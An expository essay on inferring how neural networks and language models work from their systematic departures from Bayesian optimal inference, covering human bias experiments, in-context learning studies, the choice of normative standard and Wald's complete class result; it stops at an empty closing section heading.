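# Inferring how neural networks work from where they depart from optimal inference

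## Inferring a procedure from its mistakes

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, until it does well at some task, but doesn't produce a description of how the network works. Researchers can investigate this by tracing the network's internal parts or by studying its errors, as psychologists have done with people for half a century. To study the errors, they work out what an ideal reasoner would predict from the same information, measure where the network's predictions differ, and ask what kind of procedure would produce those differences.

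The *standard* is the ideal procedure to which the network is compared. It is usually Bayesian, which means it starts with stated prior probabilities and an assumption about how the data arose, then updates those probabilities by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. A *departure* is a systematic, repeatable difference between the network's predictions and the standard's. An *error signature* is a pattern of departures across several conditions. The *mechanism* is the algorithm the network runs and the components that carry it out. The method is to infer the mechanism from the error signature, but different mechanisms can produce the same signature.

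### Engineers and lawyers

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic example in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Their subjects read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. The experimenters told some subjects that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse.

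Bayes' rule gives the correct relation between the two sets of answers. In terms of odds, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sketch if the person is an engineer, divided by its probability if the person is a lawyer. Nobody knows its value for a given sketch, but it is the same in both groups, so it cancels when the first group's odds are divided by the second's. The result is (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. For any sketch, the odds on "engineer" should be about 5.44 times as high in the first group, so the experimenters can identify an error without knowing the right answer to any single question.

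The two groups of subjects gave essentially the same probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman inferred that people judge probability by resemblance, and they called this the representativeness heuristic. On this account, the more a sketch matches the stereotype of an engineer, the more likely the person seems to be an engineer, whatever the proportion of engineers among the people described.

Two further conditions make the inference much stronger. Without any sketch, subjects answered 0.7 and 0.3, so they did understand what the proportions were for. With a sketch of "Dick", a married man of high ability whose colleagues like him, they answered 0.5 in both groups, although the sketch has no bearing on the question. People who could not use proportions at all would have failed without a sketch too, and people who merely thought the sketches were strong evidence would have gone back to the proportions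 for Dick. Resemblance accounts for all three results, since Dick resembles an engineer about as much as a lawyer. (So might a habit of saying "fifty-fifty" whenever a description is no help, which the experiment does not rule out.)

The direction of the effect has held up better than its size. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes a version of the task about Jack, whose hobbies are home carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The average answer was 52.17% with 30 engineers in the group and 68.01% with 70. These averages give an odds ratio of about 1.9, and a later wave of the survey gives about 2.2. People used the proportions, but far too little. Judging by resemblance alone would give a ratio of 1, so not everyone in the sample can have judged that way. The averages are consistent with everyone giving the proportions partial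 weight, or with some people ignoring them and others using them fully.

### When an error is evidence

Researchers can infer how a network works from its mistakes by proposing a mechanism, working out the error it would produce, and looking for that error. Finding the error is weaker evidence for the mechanism if rival mechanisms would often produce it too.

Bayes' rule quantifies this. Suppose mechanisms A and B start out equally plausible, and a signature has probability 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B. Observing it multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which moves them from 50:50 to 53:47. If the signature still has probability 0.9 under A but only 0.1 under B, the multiplier is 9 and the odds move to 90:10.

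Weak signatures add up slowly. Ten of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would move even odds to about 76:24, but only if they were independent under each mechanism, which ten variants of one test rarely are. Researchers often make such comparisons on a logarithmic scale, where separate pieces of evidence add. The unit is the nat, which is a factor of about 2.7 in odds. The weak signature contributes 0.12 nats and the strong one 2.2, but neither figure accounts for a mechanism C that nobody has thought of.

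The same arithmetic shows why success is poor evidence about an algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts, or in a network the weights and units, that carry out the steps. Marr's example was a cash register. The order of the items does not affect the total, and this fact about arithmetic belongs to the computational level.

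Every correct algorithm for adding prices gives the correct total, so a correct total has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of them. Suppose one cash register rounds each price to the nearest dollar before adding, while another adds first and rounds the total. They give the same total when every price is in whole dollars. For ten items at $1.40, the first shows $10 and the second shows $14. We can infer from the error when the register rounds, but not what it is made of.

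Ku and colleagues describe a real case in models that take images as well as text. These models easily find a target that differs from everything around it, but when only a combination of features defines the target, their accuracy falls as the number of other objects grows. When describing scenes, they also attach one object's colour to another object's shape, more often when the objects share features. One would expect these errors from a system that processes all the objects at once with shared representations, because a system that handled them one at a time would have much less opportunity to mix them up.

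A system that makes such an error may still have the correct procedure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes this point about people: psychologists take a bias as evidence that humans use a different heuristic in certain contexts, not that they are incapable of the right reasoning. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's subjects used the proportions correctly until they saw a sketch.

### Coins, order and exchangeability

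Many of the experiments on neural networks use coin flips, because there the standard is easy to calculate. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ. A Bayesian needs a prior distribution over θ, and the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The numbers a and b act roughly like heads and tails already seen, and setting both to 1 makes every value of θ equally likely. A particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability θ^h × (1−θ)^t. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with a+h in place of a and b+t in place of b. The probability of heads on the next flip, known as the posterior predictive, is then

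(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

After four heads and one tail, starting from a = b = 1, this comes to 5/7, or about 0.71.

The formula depends only on the counts, not on the order of the flips. Statisticians call data *exchangeable* when their joint probability is the same in every order. With the prior above, every arrangement of three heads and three tails has a probability of 1/140. Exchangeable flips need not be independent. Here, a head on the first flip raises the probability of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3, because it is evidence that the coin favors heads.

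People depart from this standard as well. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people regard H-T-H-T-T-H as a more likely run of coin tosses than H-H-H-T-T-T, although a fair coin produces each with probability 1/64. They also described an urn of red and white balls, with two thirds in one colour and one third in the other, and asked how confident one should be that most of the balls are red. Each red draw doubles the odds and each white draw halves them, so four reds and one white give 8 to 1, while twelve reds and eight whites give 16 to 1. Most people find the smaller sample more convincing. It has the higher *proportion* of red, which suggests that they are comparing proportions.

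Exchangeability is useful for the same reason as the engineers and lawyers problem. If the flips are exchangeable, any effect of their order on a prediction is a departure from optimal inference, and the researcher can detect it without knowing the prior. If the coin's bias drifts over time, however, giving recent flips more weight is correct, and researchers disagree about which assumption to judge a network by.

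### What a transformer does with a sequence

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several *attention heads* move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a score for each position it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average learned transformations of the lists at those positions. The layer adds the result to the list at the given position, and a small network then processes each position separately. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

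A *causal mask* lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so that a model in training can't read the next token instead of predicting it. Attention's weighted average doesn't by itself depend on the order of the tokens, so transformers usually also have a *positional encoding*, a signal that marks each token's position. Language requires this because word order changes meaning, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". When a transformer reads a series of coin flips, its prediction should depend only on the counts of heads and tails, but the mask and the encoding both let order affect it.

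The flips appear in the prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed while it processes them. A model can still adapt to a task from examples in its prompt, called *demonstrations*, each with an input and a label. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Much of the research on transformers' errors is meant to identify the algorithm they run when they learn this way.

### From human subjects to language models

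Psychologists first gave neural networks the tests they already used on people. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the 175-billion-weight model twelve short written problems from the literature. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make. One problem describes Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman. GPT-3 rated her as more likely to be a "bank teller and active feminist" than a "bank teller", which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

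GPT-3 may have made these errors because it used something like a human heuristic, or because it recalled the usual answers to famous problems, which its training text may well have contained. The errors alone hardly distinguish these explanations, so Binz and Schulz altered the problems. In one, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green; they asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, and GPT-3 answered 20%. In a well-known puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball, they changed a line to state that the bat costs a dollar more than the *bat*, and GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong price for the ball. Matching to familiar text would produce these answers, but a human heuristic would not easily do so.

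They also used tasks that a computer program generated trial by trial. In one, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. People explore partly on purpose, by trying the machine they know less about, and they do so more when many choices remain. GPT-3 outperformed the human players overall but showed no sign of this directed exploration, a difference in procedure that its score alone would not have shown.

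More recent experiments show that a language model can make a human error because it has been given text about people making it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The larger amount explains that preference, yet the models' own choices between gambles shifted towards Tenits. When Yechiam and Tarabeih supplied research abstracts on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, a stronger bias in the abstract predicted a stronger bias in the model's answers.

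The human-like errors have also changed from one generation of models to the next. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) found that intuitive mistakes typical of GPT-3 had disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, was mostly right on all ten belief questions, while its predecessor was mostly right on two.

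In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) got a different result on the engineer and lawyer task itself when they instructed language models to answer as particular people from the Twin-2K-500 sample. Every model gave a lower probability that Jack was an engineer when the group had 30 engineers than when it had 70. Three of the models often returned the stated proportion, as if Jack's mathematical puzzles were no evidence. This is close to the opposite of the error Tversky and Kahneman described. Known human biases look like a poor source of candidate mechanisms for these models.

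### Errors predicted from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) took its candidates from the task language models are trained on, predicting the next word of Internet text (autoregression). Its main prediction was that a model will do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

The argument again uses Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

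P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, each coded message has only one decoding, so the first factor should determine the answer and P(output), the sentence's probability as ordinary text, should not matter. But a network learns the first factor only approximately, so wrong sentences keep some probability. If the right sentence fits the code 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more probable as ordinary text, the product favours the wrong sentence by 50 to 1.

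GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. In one wrong answer, GPT-4 decoded a remark that something was "not exactly planned from the beginning" as a fluent sentence about being unprepared for the apocalypse. That message used a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than a shift of 13.

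These results are strong evidence against the network simply moving each letter back the required number of places, since that procedure would work equally well for every sentence and every shift. Another possibility is that the network has had less practice with rare words, but that should cause trouble when they appear in the input as well as in the output. McCoy and colleagues had predicted that output probability would matter more than input probability, and it did. When GPT-4 was *encoding* sentences, its accuracy fell only from 21% to 11% as the input became less probable. This asymmetry is probably better evidence for their account than the basic effect, because fewer competing explanations predict it.

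McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not specify an algorithm. They claim only that GPT-4's behaviour should resemble that of a system that computes the two factors and multiplies them, not that GPT-4 does this itself. In Marr's terms, the explanation is computational, and many algorithms would satisfy it. They also say that some of these tasks are harder than others for a language model, without claiming that any are impossible.

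### Later tests on reasoning models

Models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 often generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early example, OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's accuracy on the cipher still rose with the probability of the answer, from 47% to 92%. The gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared, but it returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter. o1-preview built acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more reasoning tokens, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. These results come from a preview model released in September 2024, several generations behind the best models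 of late 2026.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares newer reasoning models with an exact Bayesian standard. In the game it uses, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time. People succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best language models.

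Guiomar and colleagues separated two sources of error by keeping each player's sequence of tries and replacing the final answer with the best one those tries allowed. Any improvement measures the loss from poor inference, and the remaining gap to perfect play measures the loss from poor choice of what to try. People and models using extended reasoning had similar scores, but people lost 5.8 percentage points through inference and 1.5 through their choice of buttons, while the models lost 2.9 and 5.1. Extended reasoning had reduced the models' inference loss by 10.9 points on average, but their loss from choosing buttons by only 3.0.

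Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of the errors in which one number sets how the weight of evidence varies across rounds. At zero, all rounds count equally. Positive values give more weight to recent rounds (a recency effect) and negative values to early ones (a primacy effect). The fit for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, showed a primacy effect at low reasoning effort and almost equal weighting at high effort. They also looked for this difference in the network's internal activity. In one game, the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. At high effort, the activity moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the pattern typical of choosing A and settled there by round 14, while at low effort it stayed near the C pattern throughout. This match between the fit and the activity is a correlation in one example game, and Guiomar and colleagues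 did not alter the activity to test whether the choice would change.

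## Choosing the standard that defines a mistake

The rules of the four-button game defined perfect play. In most tests of neural networks, the experimenter has more freedom to choose the standard, and that choice can determine whether a prediction counts as a mistake. For example, researchers can calculate two reasonable standards exactly for small transformers trained on linear regression, and the same network can meet one but not the other.

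### One network, two priors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict numbers from examples. Each example pairs an input x, a list of eight random numbers, with a target y:

y = w · x + noise

Here w is a hidden list of eight weights, w · x is the sum of each weight times the matching input, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The same w generates every example in a sequence of up to 16, and the network predicts each target from the examples before it. A *task* is one setting of w.

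Every training sequence used one of M tasks, which were drawn from a Gaussian distribution before training. This leaves two candidates for the prior. One gives each of the M training tasks a probability of 1/M and every other task zero. The other is the original Gaussian, which allows any task.

When the loss is squared error, the best prediction uses the posterior mean of w. Under the finite prior, each training task wᵢ gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples so far:

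weight of wᵢ ∝ exp( −Σ(y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ² )

The estimate of w is the average of the training tasks, using these weights scaled to add up to 1. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with shrinkage towards zero, which has less effect as examples accumulate. Later papers call the two procedures the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor.

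The memorising and generalising predictors can disagree sharply. Suppose there is one weight instead of eight, and the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the memorising predictor estimates w at 0.96 and the generalising predictor at 0.40. After 16 identical examples, the memorising estimate is 1.00, because its prior rules out all values between −1 and 1, while the generalising estimate is 0.49.

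With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor, so it was near-optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With 32,768 training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. But its error on the training tasks was then higher than the memorising predictor's, which is the lowest possible, even though training rewarded only accuracy on those tasks. Its predictions were near-optimal under the Gaussian prior but biased under the finite prior, because they gave weight to many tasks that could not occur.

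To test whether the network just hadn't trained for long enough to memorise so many tasks, Raventós and colleagues gave it more sequences per task. The extra data made it more like the memorising predictor below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. A smaller network had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, which didn't move when they quadrupled the training time to 2 million steps.

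They also tried a memorising predictor that replaced each training task with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks, which is evidence against the simplest version of the failed-memorisation explanation. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights in w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Penalising large weights in the network lowered the threshold, and adding capacity to the small network raised it.

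### When each solution appears

Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, since it departs from the optimum for the training distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replied that the answer depends on the assumptions. They treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors, in which a simpler predictor starts out more probable. After N training steps, the log odds on memorising are

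γN^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each needs. The memorising predictor is usually more complex because it must store every task. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the advantage in loss can outweigh the complexity term, and the network then loses its ability to handle new tasks. This switch comes later when there are more tasks.

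Fitting only three numbers, α, β and γ, was enough to predict the networks' outputs very well (an average R² of 0.97 for regression), including in conditions not used for the fit. This is good evidence that the trade-off describes how behaviour changes during training, but a network could behave this way without storing two predictors and averaging them.

The two groups disagree about what happens during very long training. In a task with urns of coloured balls, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even at high task diversity, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards ridge regression. Experiments with Markov chains, in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next, suggest that both could be right. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of two thresholds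 in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the network soon memorises the chains. Between the two, it first generalises and later memorises. Above the upper one, they expect it to generalise indefinitely. They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits that form at different speeds, and the upper one to limited capacity for representing chains. They inferred the upper threshold partly by extrapolating from how the delay before memorising grows with the number of chains.

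The number of tasks may not be the real cause. When researchers increase it with total training fixed, each task gets less data. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separated the two and found that networks kept retrieving memorised tasks as long as the amount of data per task was maintained. Networks of every width tested made the transition, though wider ones made it at higher diversity. This doesn't fit easily with the regression result, where more data per task strengthened generalisation above the threshold. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the broad pattern in a simplified model, where the loss on test data rises during training with few tasks and falls with many. The prior that best describes a network can therefore change during training.

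### The choices a standard contains

The memorising and generalising predictors differ only in their priors. Besides a prior, a complete standard includes an assumption about how the data were generated, a loss function, and a choice of what the predictions should match.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a network's prior instead of assuming one. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) had a trained network generate a long sequence from an empty prompt, then calculated which task would best explain it. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the network's implicit prior. When the network was trained on eight tasks, the sample clustered around those eight and did not resemble the Gaussian. The method relies on the generated sequences being close to exchangeable (or satisfying a similar condition for Markov chains), which is hard to verify.

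Both regression standards assume that the same w applies to the whole sequence. If w could change halfway through, the best predictor would give more weight to recent examples, as with the drifting coin.

The loss determines which feature of the posterior matters. Predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error, predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and predicting the full set of probabilities minimizes expected log loss. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two priors, one smooth and one with a spike at zero. After a single observation, the two posteriors have the same mean, but one has a single peak and the other has two. Comparing mean predictions therefore cannot distinguish a network using one prior from a network using the other.

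A network's predictions can be judged against its training distribution, the task as the experimenter sees it, or the world, and a network that is right by one of these standards will look biased by the other two. Consider again a coin that has landed heads four times and tails once. A network trained on coins of every bias should give heads a probability of 0.71. If the experimenter uses only coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the right answer is 0.79. For an ordinary coin from someone's pocket, it is barely above 0.5. Similarly, GPT-4's tendency to decode ciphers into common sentences is an error in the task, but common sentences were a good bet in the training text.

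### Wald's complete class result

Since the standard depends on a prior, how much behaviour could be justified by some choice of prior? The statistician Abraham Wald answered this in the 1940s. A decision rule specifies a response to every possible observation. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald's complete class result is that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior.

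Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and someone must guess which after seeing one flip. There are four rules that don't involve chance:

| Rule | Error rate, 80% coin | Error rate, 20% coin | Prior probability of the 80% coin for which the rule is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the flip | 20% | 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always guess "80%" | 0% | 100% | 0.8 or more |
| Always guess "20%" | 100% | 0% | 0.2 or less |
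| Oppose the flip | 80% | 80% | none |

Always guessing "80%" is the best rule for anyone who was already confident enough that the coin was the 80% one. It is also the best rule for someone with an even prior who thinks that missing an 80% coin is more than four times as bad as the opposite mistake. So if a network always guesses "80%", we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the cause is the prior, the loss, or a failure to look at the flip. Neither a prior nor a loss of this kind could justify guessing against the flip, because following the flip does better with either coin.

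The simple version of the theorem requires a finite number of possible states, and a set of achievable expected losses that is bounded below and includes its boundary. When there are infinitely many states, as with w in the regression problem, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. The theorem also assumes that the states and the loss are already specified. It applies to whole rules, so one odd answer is little evidence for or against a network being optimal. Nor does it imply that all behaviour is optimal. Real networks are noisy, and for each one, some other rule probably has a slightly lower expected loss in every state. Still, a network may be very close to optimal for a prior that the experimenter never considered.

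A network makes a mistake if its predictions depend on the order of independent flips of a coin with a fixed bias. Averaging its predictions over all orders of the same flips would lower its expected log loss, whatever the bias.

### The dispute over narrow norms

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky defended their work in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* against criticism from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who replied with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. Gigerenzer objected that they treated one reading of probability theory as the only correct norm and applied it regardless of content. Some statisticians hold that probabilities describe frequencies and that a single event has no probability. On their view, people break no law of probability when they rate Linda, a fictional woman in one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments,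 as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When experimenters ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, far fewer people make the error.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that people constantly judge single events and act on those judgments, so it matters whether the judgments are coherent. They had already reported in 1983 that asking about frequencies reduces the error. They argued that the error returns when separate groups judge the two options, so that nobody can compare them directly. If so, asking about frequencies makes people more likely to notice the rule, which does not show that their original answers were correct.

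I think the more useful part of the dispute for neural networks concerns sampling.

The proportion of engineers in the group is the right prior only if someone drew the sketch at random from that group, but the original sketches were invented. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and two colleagues published in 1988, subjects drew the sketches from an urn, and their answers came closer to Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer also argued that random sampling matters in studies of overconfidence, which disappeared in some experiments when the quiz questions were a random sample instead of a selection of tricky ones. Kahneman and Tversky cited other experiments in which overconfidence remained even with random questions.

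Gigerenzer also complained that "representativeness" is too vague to predict anything. Kahneman and Tversky answered that one group of subjects can rate how similar a person is to a stereotype, and those ratings predict another group's probability judgments, so the heuristic can fail a test. The worry about sampling applies fully to networks, but the worry about single events matters little, because an experimenter can generate as many sequences as needed and check a prediction against frequencies.

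### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Other critics applied the argument to models that portray people as optimal. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Matt Jones and Bradley Love, 2011) argues that the explanation in these models comes mostly from the hypotheses and the prior rather than from Bayes' rule, and that modellers often choose both without measuring the environment or considering how the mind might do the calculation. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, 2012) adds that researchers adjust priors, likelihoods and losses after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a non-Bayesian model fits equally well. In one of its examples, from motion perception, a prior favouring slow movement explains why low-contrast patterns tend to look slower than they are. At higher speeds, low-contrast patterns can look faster, and a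 modeller can revise the prior to explain that as well.

Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied in 2012 that the Bayesian framework is a language for writing models, and that the individual models make predictions that can fail. Measuring the prior independently also helps expose errors. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had collected real figures for quantities such as film earnings and human lifespans, and asked people to predict a total from a partial value. Most answers were close to optimal for the measured distributions. But people overestimated the reigns of pharaohs, an error that a model with an adjustable prior would have hidden. Michael Mozer and colleagues showed in 2008 that the group averages could come from individuals who each remembered only a few cases, so near-optimal averages did not show that anyone was doing Bayesian inference.

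The regression work addresses part of the criticism. Wurgaft and colleagues fixed both candidate priors in advance and tested their formula on conditions they hadn't used to fit it. The preference for simplicity is more flexible, because it depends on a compression-based estimate of complexity and a fitted exponent.

### Priors known by construction and priors over programs

The most reliable way to know the prior is to train the network on data drawn from it. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. They tested both on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Bayesian predictors using the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits. Each network had learned its own prior almost exactly. A researcher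 who judged one by the other's prior would have found a bias that came entirely from the choice of standard.

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model in this sense. One response is to use a very general prior, such as the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which favours data that short programs can produce. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defines a version of it as the fraction of random programs whose output begins with the data. No computer can calculate this exactly, but Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models*, built a small version that a computer can. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a machine with only five kinds of instruction, and gave shorter programs more weight. After some examples of inputs and outputs, the probability of an answer is

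(weight of the programs that fit the examples and give that answer) / (weight of all programs that fit the examples)

They compared this standard with the probabilities of 46 language models and, as a reference, with a predictor that always gives equal probability to 0, 1 and the end of the output. All but one of the models were further from the standard than the reference was, even though models in the wider test answered up to 92% of questions correctly. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol got 86% right but scored 0.33 on a scale where the reference scores 0.5 and the standard scores 1, so a study that measured only accuracy would have judged it very differently.

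Ozelim and Zenil are right not to call the gap irrational. They told the models in the prompt that one fixed program had produced the examples, but did not describe the machine or the prior. The prior depends heavily on the machine. Their machine's memory starts filled with zeros, so short programs print zeros easily, and the raw prior gave only a 28% chance that an output would begin with 1. They corrected for this by treating 0 and 1 symmetrically, but a different machine could favour different patterns. Their standard is optimal for the prior they declared, and they say it is not universal.

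The standard is not optimal for Ozelim and Zenil's own test questions, because they selected tasks by length and difficulty instead of drawing them from the prior. Where the standard gave at least a 50% chance that an output was about to end, the output ended 20% of the time. The models' average estimate was 24%, so their supposed error was the better forecast. Where the standard gave less than a 10% chance, the output ended 0.7% of the time and the models gave 43%, which is a mistake whether judged against the standard or the actual outcomes. When Ozelim and Zenil ignored endings and scored only the 0s and 1s, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the standard than the reference.

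They also calculated how low a prior probability the true program would need for the models' predictions to be optimal. If the examples contain no noise, a Bayesian who gives the true program a prior probability of q can lose at most −log₂ q bits over the whole sequence. In 86.7% of 23,998 sequences, the models lost more than 10 bits, so the prior would have to give the true program a probability below 1 in 1,024. That isn't absurdly small for one program among millions, and the result doesn't exclude every prior, but anyone who claims the models are optimal for some prior would have to accept this bound.

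### Prompts unlike the training data

Even researchers who know the training prior exactly may be unable to predict from it what a network will do with unfamiliar prompts. *A Research Question*, an undated note, describes a simple case in which a network is trained on sequences where one symbol appears either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, then tested on a sequence where the frequency is 1/2. Each occurrence doubles the odds on 2/3, and each non-occurrence halves them. If the symbol occurs ten more times than it fails to occur, which is ordinary in 100 fair trials, the odds reach 1,024 to 1. The Bayesian predictor then puts almost all its probability on one false hypothesis, and may later shift it to the other. Predicting 2/3 gives an average loss of about 1.085 bits per symbol, whereas a predictor that kept equal weight on both hypotheses would predict 1/2 and have a loss of 1 bit.

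Training does little to determine which of these a network will do, because evenly balanced sequences are rare. They make up about 1 in 4,500 training sequences of 100 symbols and fewer than 1 in 400 billion of those with 400 symbols. Two networks could treat them in opposite ways and have almost the same training loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that training does not uniquely determine the behaviour of models that predict one token at a time.

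Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested this in small experiments in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*. On unfamiliar prompts, transformers were less likely than Bayesian inference to settle on a single hypothesis. They compare this to tempered inference, which reduces the weight of the evidence. In the example above, tempering by a factor of ten would turn odds of 1,024 to 1 into 2 to 1 and give a prediction of 0.56, which is much nearer the truth, so departing from Bayes would be an advantage. They also found that transformers could combine learned rules in new ways when every hypothesis in the prior gave the prompt a probability of zero, which leaves the prompt without a Bayesian posterior. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, an abstract reporting closely related experiments, suggests that the networks learn general algorithms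 as well as fitting the training data.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that diverse training allows networks to handle tasks with zero probability density under the training distribution. A standard based strictly on that distribution is not useful for assessing this success.

Other networks do keep following Bayes' rule outside their training data, even when this leads to poor predictions. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each token encodes the states of two independent chains, and then scrambled the token labels. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes two independent chains can never fully adapt to the scrambled labels, and they predicted that it would have a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, its extra loss was 2.299 bits, and the transformer's was 2.309.

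These results are compatible with the finding about combined rules, because the scrambled sequences were improbable but not impossible under the training prior, so the posterior stayed well defined. That doesn't explain why some networks spread probability across several hypotheses where Bayes' rule would put nearly all of it on one. Aswadi and colleagues found another case in regression, where a network trained on eight tasks matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior on unfamiliar prompts. They could not tell whether the network had really departed from both or their method of recovering its posterior had failed.

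### What to settle before the test

Researchers who call a departure a bias need to choose the prior, the data-generating process, the loss and the target before looking at the errors. Otherwise they can produce the finding through their choice of standard. If each of ten standards had an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious departure, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40%. When several priors are reasonable, researchers can report results for all of them. A departure that appears under every one is much stronger evidence about the network's inference itself.

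The test questions should come from the distribution that the standard assumes, or the researchers should run the standard on the same questions and report how well it does. They should also report how long the network had been trained, because a network that generalises at one point may memorise later. Finally, they need to decide what to tell the network. Ozelim and Zenil note that their own benchmark still lacks one control, which is describing the machine and the prior in the prompt. If this brought the models close to the standard, the original gap would mostly reflect a different prior. If the gap remained even though the models understood the description, the evidence that they update incorrectly would be considerably stronger.

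## Coin flips and the discounting of older evidence

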